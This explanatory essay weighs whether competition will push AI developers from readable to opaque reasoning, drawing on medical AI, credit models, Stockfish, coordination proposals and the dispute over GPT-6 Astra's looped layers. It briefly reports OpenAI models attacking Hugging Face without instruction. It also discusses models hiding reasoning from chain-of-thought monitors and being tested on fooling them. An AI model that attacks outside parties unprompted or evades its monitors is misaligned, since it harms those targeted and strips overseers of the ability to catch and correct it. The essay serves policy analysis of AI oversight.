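The philosopher Alex John London defends judging medical AI by its performance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a specific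 task, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it means using a less accurate system.

The comparison with drugs works best for a system that researchers have tested the way they test drugs. A trial of aspirin compares patients who get it with patients who don't. Researchers had tested the pneumonia models only on records of patients whom doctors had already treated, which is why the asthma pattern looked medically sound. A trial could have exposed the error, but some asthmatic patients might have died in it. Models can also fail in new settings, as the retinal system did on an unfamiliar scanner, so evidence from one hospital may not apply to another.

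Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to explanations for a different reason. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor has to guess what the network found there, and she tends to assume it was what she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead of explanations for individual patients.

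Rudin agrees that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable. An explanation that always matched the original model would be equivalent to it, so any simpler one must be wrong in places. But she concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can read directly. She disagrees with Ghassemi and colleagues about how much accuracy a readable model loses and how many dangerous errors validation would miss. The pneumonia data support Rudin on both counts. For skin lesions, where the concept model made a third more errors, the case for validating the ordinary network is stronger.

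### Experiments with clinicians

Explanations could still be worth having if they helped clinicians notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure from written cases and chest x-rays. Some saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps as explanations.

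| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues had reported a similar result in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), an experiment in which 220 prescribers chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

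These results cast doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's exemption, that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely primarily on it. The agency's guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. But neither experiment tested a model that has to work through named concepts. A clinician can recognise "asthma lowers risk" as a dangerous claim, but she can't learn from a heat map what the model found. The doctors who caught the asthma error were also examining a model before anyone used it, and had time to think about each term. Readability may be more useful at that stage than during patient care.

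### Reasons for the clinician, not the patient

American regulators have mostly asked for evidence that medical AI performs well. They exempt a limited class of software from device regulation if its advice can be reviewed, so developers of that software can compare the cost of making it reviewable with the cost of seeking authorisation. Image software, which accounts for most of the AI devices on the market, has never been eligible for the exemption. The large number of opaque radiology products is therefore weak evidence that readability was too expensive, because readability would not have exempted them from regulation.

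A lender must give its reasons to the person refused credit, and can't replace them with proof that its model is accurate. The FDA's fourth condition, by contrast, concerns what the clinician can review, and gives the patient no right to an explanation. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its advice.

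## Judging whether competition will reward unreadable systems

Most AI developers are not required to give reasons for decisions, as lenders are, or to make their software reviewable by clinicians. Whether they keep a readable design depends mainly on its benefits and drawbacks for them.

### What a developer would compare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could earn $100 million a year in revenue from an opaque language model. Running it would cost $40 million and everything else another $40 million, leaving a profit of $20 million. A readable version, whose written reasoning a monitor can follow, would be worth an extra $6 million a year to the developer, with $2 million each from finding faults faster, from customers who would pay to know why the model acted as it did, and from lower liability and fewer penalties.

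If the readable version costs a fraction r more to run, the developer gains by keeping it as long as

r × $40 million < $6 million

so r has to stay below 15%. A 10% increase in running cost comes to $4 million, and the developer keeps the readable version. A 200% increase comes to $80 million, which is far more than readability is worth to it.

A rival can change this. If both companies sell readable models, they can raise their prices to cover the extra running cost. If the rival switches to an opaque model and cuts its price, the developer has to match that price and pay the extra cost itself. The table gives the developer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, assuming customers buy the same amount at any of these prices.

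| Extra running cost | Both readable | Rival opaque, readability worth $6m | Rival opaque, readability worth $3m | Both opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| 200% | 26 | −54 | −57 | 20 |

At 10%, the developer should stay readable even after its rival has switched, because 22 is more than 20. But the rival's switch may make readability less valuable. If the rival's cheaper model sells well and no regulator objects, customers may stop asking to see the reasoning, and the threat of penalties fades. If the value of readability falls to $3 million, the developer does better by switching too.

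At 200%, each company earns $26 million if neither switches. But a company that switched first and kept charging the old price would earn $100 million, so each has a strong reason to switch first. After the price cuts, each earns $20 million, $6 million less than before, though their customers pay much less.

The developer also counts only the benefits it receives. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Hugging Face and any company that a similar attack might hit next also benefit from that, but they don't pay OpenAI to keep its models readable.

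Nobody has published real values for this comparison. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the computing cost of monitoring its own systems at 20%. That figure covers monitoring in general, so it isn't an estimate of r, but it suggests a leading developer will accept a double-digit increase in computing costs for oversight.

### How Stockfish dropped its readable evaluation

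A readable design and an unreadable one have competed inside the same chess program. Stockfish, a free chess engine, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. Until August 2020, it computed the score with a formula based on chess concepts, which experts had written by hand and tuned in test games. Its developers then added NNUE, a small neural network that was trained on the scores of millions of positions and computes the score from basic inputs.

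Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the versions. In 60,000 fast games, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points, or an expected score of 63%. In 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. With the network, the engine examined positions at half its former speed, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The unreadable evaluation therefore won despite needing more computation per position.

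The developers kept the hand-written evaluation unchanged for five releases in case it could supply extra inputs to the network or improve the search. It did neither, and they deleted it in 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the code made up about a quarter of the program and had become unimportant for playing strength. By then, the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was good enough. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. The developers accepted slightly weaker play so that they no longer had to maintain the readable code. In the next release, Stockfish 16.1, a second, smaller network took over scoring those lopsided positions.

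By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had been about 90 points three years earlier, but since then nobody had been improving the hand-written evaluation, and the developers had tuned the rest of the engine to suit the network.

Even the original 93 points can't all be attributed to readability, because people had chosen the concepts and also written the rule for combining them, as with the attribute classifiers of 2009. A network that learned how to combine the same concepts might have lost much less. The chess test proposed earlier would measure this.

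Stockfish's developers also had little to gain from a readable evaluation. They could test any change in tens of thousands of games, so they didn't need to read the evaluation to know whether it worked, and a bad move harms nobody. Some users did value it. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one of them argued that strong players could learn from positions where the two evaluations disagreed, and that many grandmasters found this useful. Another user, syzygy, replied that keeping the old evaluation was a judgement call for the maintainers, since it was a lot of code to look after. The users who benefited didn't have to do that work. Stockfish is therefore good evidence of what happens when readability brings a developer almost nothing, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if its customers might sue it.

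### The Bitter Lesson and its exceptions

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems and that this helps at first. Eventually, he says, general methods that can use more and more computation, namely search and learning, do far better. In chess, one of his examples, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.

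Stockfish's change of evaluation fits this pattern closely. Stockfish 12 kept its alpha-beta search, which uses explicit rules to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. People designed those rules and can follow them, but Stockfish's continued use of them doesn't count against Sutton, because search is one of the general methods he expects to win.

Lending and medicine provide better exceptions. Readable models matched boosted trees on FICO's credit data and the pneumonia records, and the retinal system made no more errors with its tissue map than without it. Sutton's argument is weakest on tabular data like the credit and pneumonia records, because more computation can't reveal whether a borrower will lose her job next year. The retinal result is harder to reconcile with his argument, although one comparison doesn't show what would happen with a thousand times more data.

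Written reasoning is the most relevant exception, because it outperformed the alternatives. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the chain of thought as a way to make models more capable that also happened to help safety. Writing out reasoning is also a way to use more computation, so Sutton could claim it as an example. But if readable text spread because it was the best available place to store intermediate results, developers have the same reason to replace it when they find a better one.

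### Three ways to coordinate

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, treat the choice as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept designs whose reasoning people can monitor, but each developer may fear being outcompeted. They consider three mechanisms:

1. Developers make voluntary commitments together.
2. A government requires monitorable reasoning from sufficiently advanced models, or encourages it, for example by buying only models that reach a certain standard.
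3. Governments make an international agreement, so that development doesn't move to countries without the rule.

Which of these is necessary depends on the size of the monitorability tax compared with the benefit to society. In the invented example, a voluntary agreement could work at a tax of 10%, because neither company gains by switching first. Each would mainly need assurance that the other won't switch. At a tax of 200%, a company could earn an extra $74 million a year by breaking the agreement while its rival kept to it, so the expected penalty would have to exceed that. A domestic law could impose such a penalty, but only on companies within its jurisdiction.

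Someone also has to check that developers comply. Delaney and colleagues outline ways to do this under each mechanism, and they want governments to start building the capacity for it now, however large the tax turns out to be.

In a post about the paper *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of its authors reports informally surveying technically minded people in AI safety about how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI matches people across most tasks. The median guess was a factor of 10, which would make a readable model cost 900% more to run, but the guesses varied hugely. The author expects opaque designs to win if the factor is above about 3, the point at which a readable model would cost 200% more.

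These guesses are weak evidence about the size of the tax. The respondents were a mixed group, they were judging systems that didn't exist, and people who work on AI safety may be more likely than others to expect large gains from a design they fear. The author accepts that nobody can know the size of the tax until opaque models outperform readable ones. But if people who want reasoning to stay readable expect a tax this large, that is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises alone.

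Successful coordination could also make things worse if it didn't last. If developers avoided unreadable designs for a few years and then went back to them, they could apply all the computing power they had built up, and capabilities might jump suddenly. The author is undecided but leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning anyway.

*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses an alternative that doesn't prohibit any design. A developer could train more powerful models only as long as the model couldn't fool its monitor, even when testers tried hard to make it do so. A developer that failed the test could build a better monitor, find another way to read the model's internal numbers, or undo the change that had made the reasoning harder to read. This rule would make readable models more competitive, because the developer of an opaque model would have to pay for the stronger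 monitor it needs. The rule depends on testers being able to get the model to evade the monitor as well as it can.

### What developers have agreed to

In 2025, researchers from several competing companies recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning, which they called a fragile opportunity (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They also recommended that developers publish monitorability results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper has around forty authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, according to TNW.

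In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers publish standard evaluations and use the scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architecture. It also advised them, all else equal, to avoid training chains of thought to look nice, since tidied text may no longer match what the model does, and to prefer designs that have to write down long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers.

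The condition "all else equal" excludes the difficult case, in which a developer adopts latent reasoning because it makes a model better or cheaper. The brief's example is a change that would slightly increase capability and make the reasoning much harder to read. A developer facing a 10% tax can use the brief's advice, but for one facing a 200% tax, the brief adds only that other considerations may override its recommendations.

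Companies have only partly followed the recommendation to publish evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often a monitor detects problems, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor detect them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one developer. This suggests that all four can be published, though the companies may not have measured them in comparable ways.

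Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office by the time it goes on the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW points out that when a model stops putting its reasoning into text, only the inputs and outputs remain. The office could therefore receive complete samples and still learn very little about how a model reasons.

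### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers in a loop, which put these norms to a serious test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

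Several researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki also feared a race, but he blamed "confused reporting" for the danger. Both fears make sense in the two-company example, because a company may give up readability when its rival has done so or when it wrongly believes that its rival has. Published figures for how much reasoning each design can hide would make that mistake less likely.

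A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed fuller disclosure. Besides measuring hidden reasoning, companies would publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they develop new architectures. They would report on internal prototypes as well as released models, partly because a design is easier to abandon early. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.

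Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 paper's first two authors. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that all three had raised concerns internally about new architectures that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agreed with them that keeping models monitorable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The statement doesn't specify what limit on hidden reasoning or what loss of performance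 the company would accept.

Anthropic has been more open in some respects. It agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. But it told employees not to share some kinds of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. The information that would show how much reasoning a design can hide is also some of the most commercially valuable, so every company has a reason to keep it secret, even one that intends to keep its systems readable.

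### Why opaque reasoning might win

People who expect competition to favour opaque reasoning start from the premise that words are inefficient. Hashim notes that looping has an obvious commercial use because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. If a company can save money this way and its customers see only the answers, it has little reason to avoid looping.

A model's written reasoning could become unreadable gradually, without any single decision to make it so. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this to the history of English. Each generation understood its parents and children, yet modern readers can't follow a sentence from King Alfred's time, partly because speakers kept shortening what they said. The analogy doesn't account for people deliberately correcting the drift, and OpenAI's models after o3 did become easier to read.

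OpenAI's research gives some support to the view that competition will reward unreadable systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed the decline in transparency partly to the wish to save computation. If that account is right, the cost of computation is already making models less readable.

### Why readable reasoning might last

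Unreadable reasoning may be less useful than it sounds, which is part of the case for readable reasoning. Astral Codex Ten argues that a looped layer lets a model apply the same knowledge again, while a new layer adds room for more knowledge. Looping also takes computation, so with a fixed amount of computation, the best design may loop a few times and still write out most of its reasoning. When the author asked the AI model Fable to estimate the gains, it guessed that doubling the layers by looping would yield roughly 3% of the progress from one model generation to the next, and that doubling them with new layers would yield roughly 25%. These figures are an AI's guesses rather than measurements, and they are hard to reconcile with the survey's median guess of a tenfold gain, though the survey concerned more radical designs.

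Readable reasoning would lose much of this protection if developers found a way to train models to reason at length without words, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Readable reasoning also helps companies build and sell systems that work. Engineers who can see where an agent went wrong can fix it sooner, and customers who let an agent use their computers may want a record of what it was trying to do. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, though apparently no law required it. These benefits should grow as agents take on work where mistakes are expensive. But customers may settle for a log of the agent's actions and a promise of compensation for mistakes, neither of which requires readable reasoning.

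### Observations that would tell them apart

The clearest sign would be how much reasoning successive models can do without writing it down. If competition favours opacity, Pachocki's factor of two should grow to five or twenty within a few model generations, and other companies should follow whichever goes first. If the best design loops only a few times, the factor should level off even without an agreement. Redwood Research's test of models that can't write any working would be a second check.

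Low depth alone wouldn't show that readable reasoning can survive competition, because companies might be holding back under an agreement that is about to fail. Their research spending would help show whether they are. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computation and staff goes into architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. A company that expected no gain from such designs would spend little on them. Heavy spending on prototypes that it never releases would suggest that something other than performance is holding it back.

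We would also learn something if a developer turned down a gain it had measured. Suppose a company published a comparison at equal total computation in which the opaque version was 30% cheaper, and released the readable one anyway. That would show that readability was worth at least that saving to the company. Giving up a 2% saving would show much less.

Customers' behaviour is the most important evidence on whether readability sells. Contracts could require access to an agent's reasoning after an incident, and insurers could charge less where they do. If buyers keep paying more for a readable model after a cheaper opaque one with similar performance appears, the $6 million in the example reflects a real benefit. If they switch within months, the benefits to developers are probably too small to keep reasoning readable without a rule that applies to all of them.
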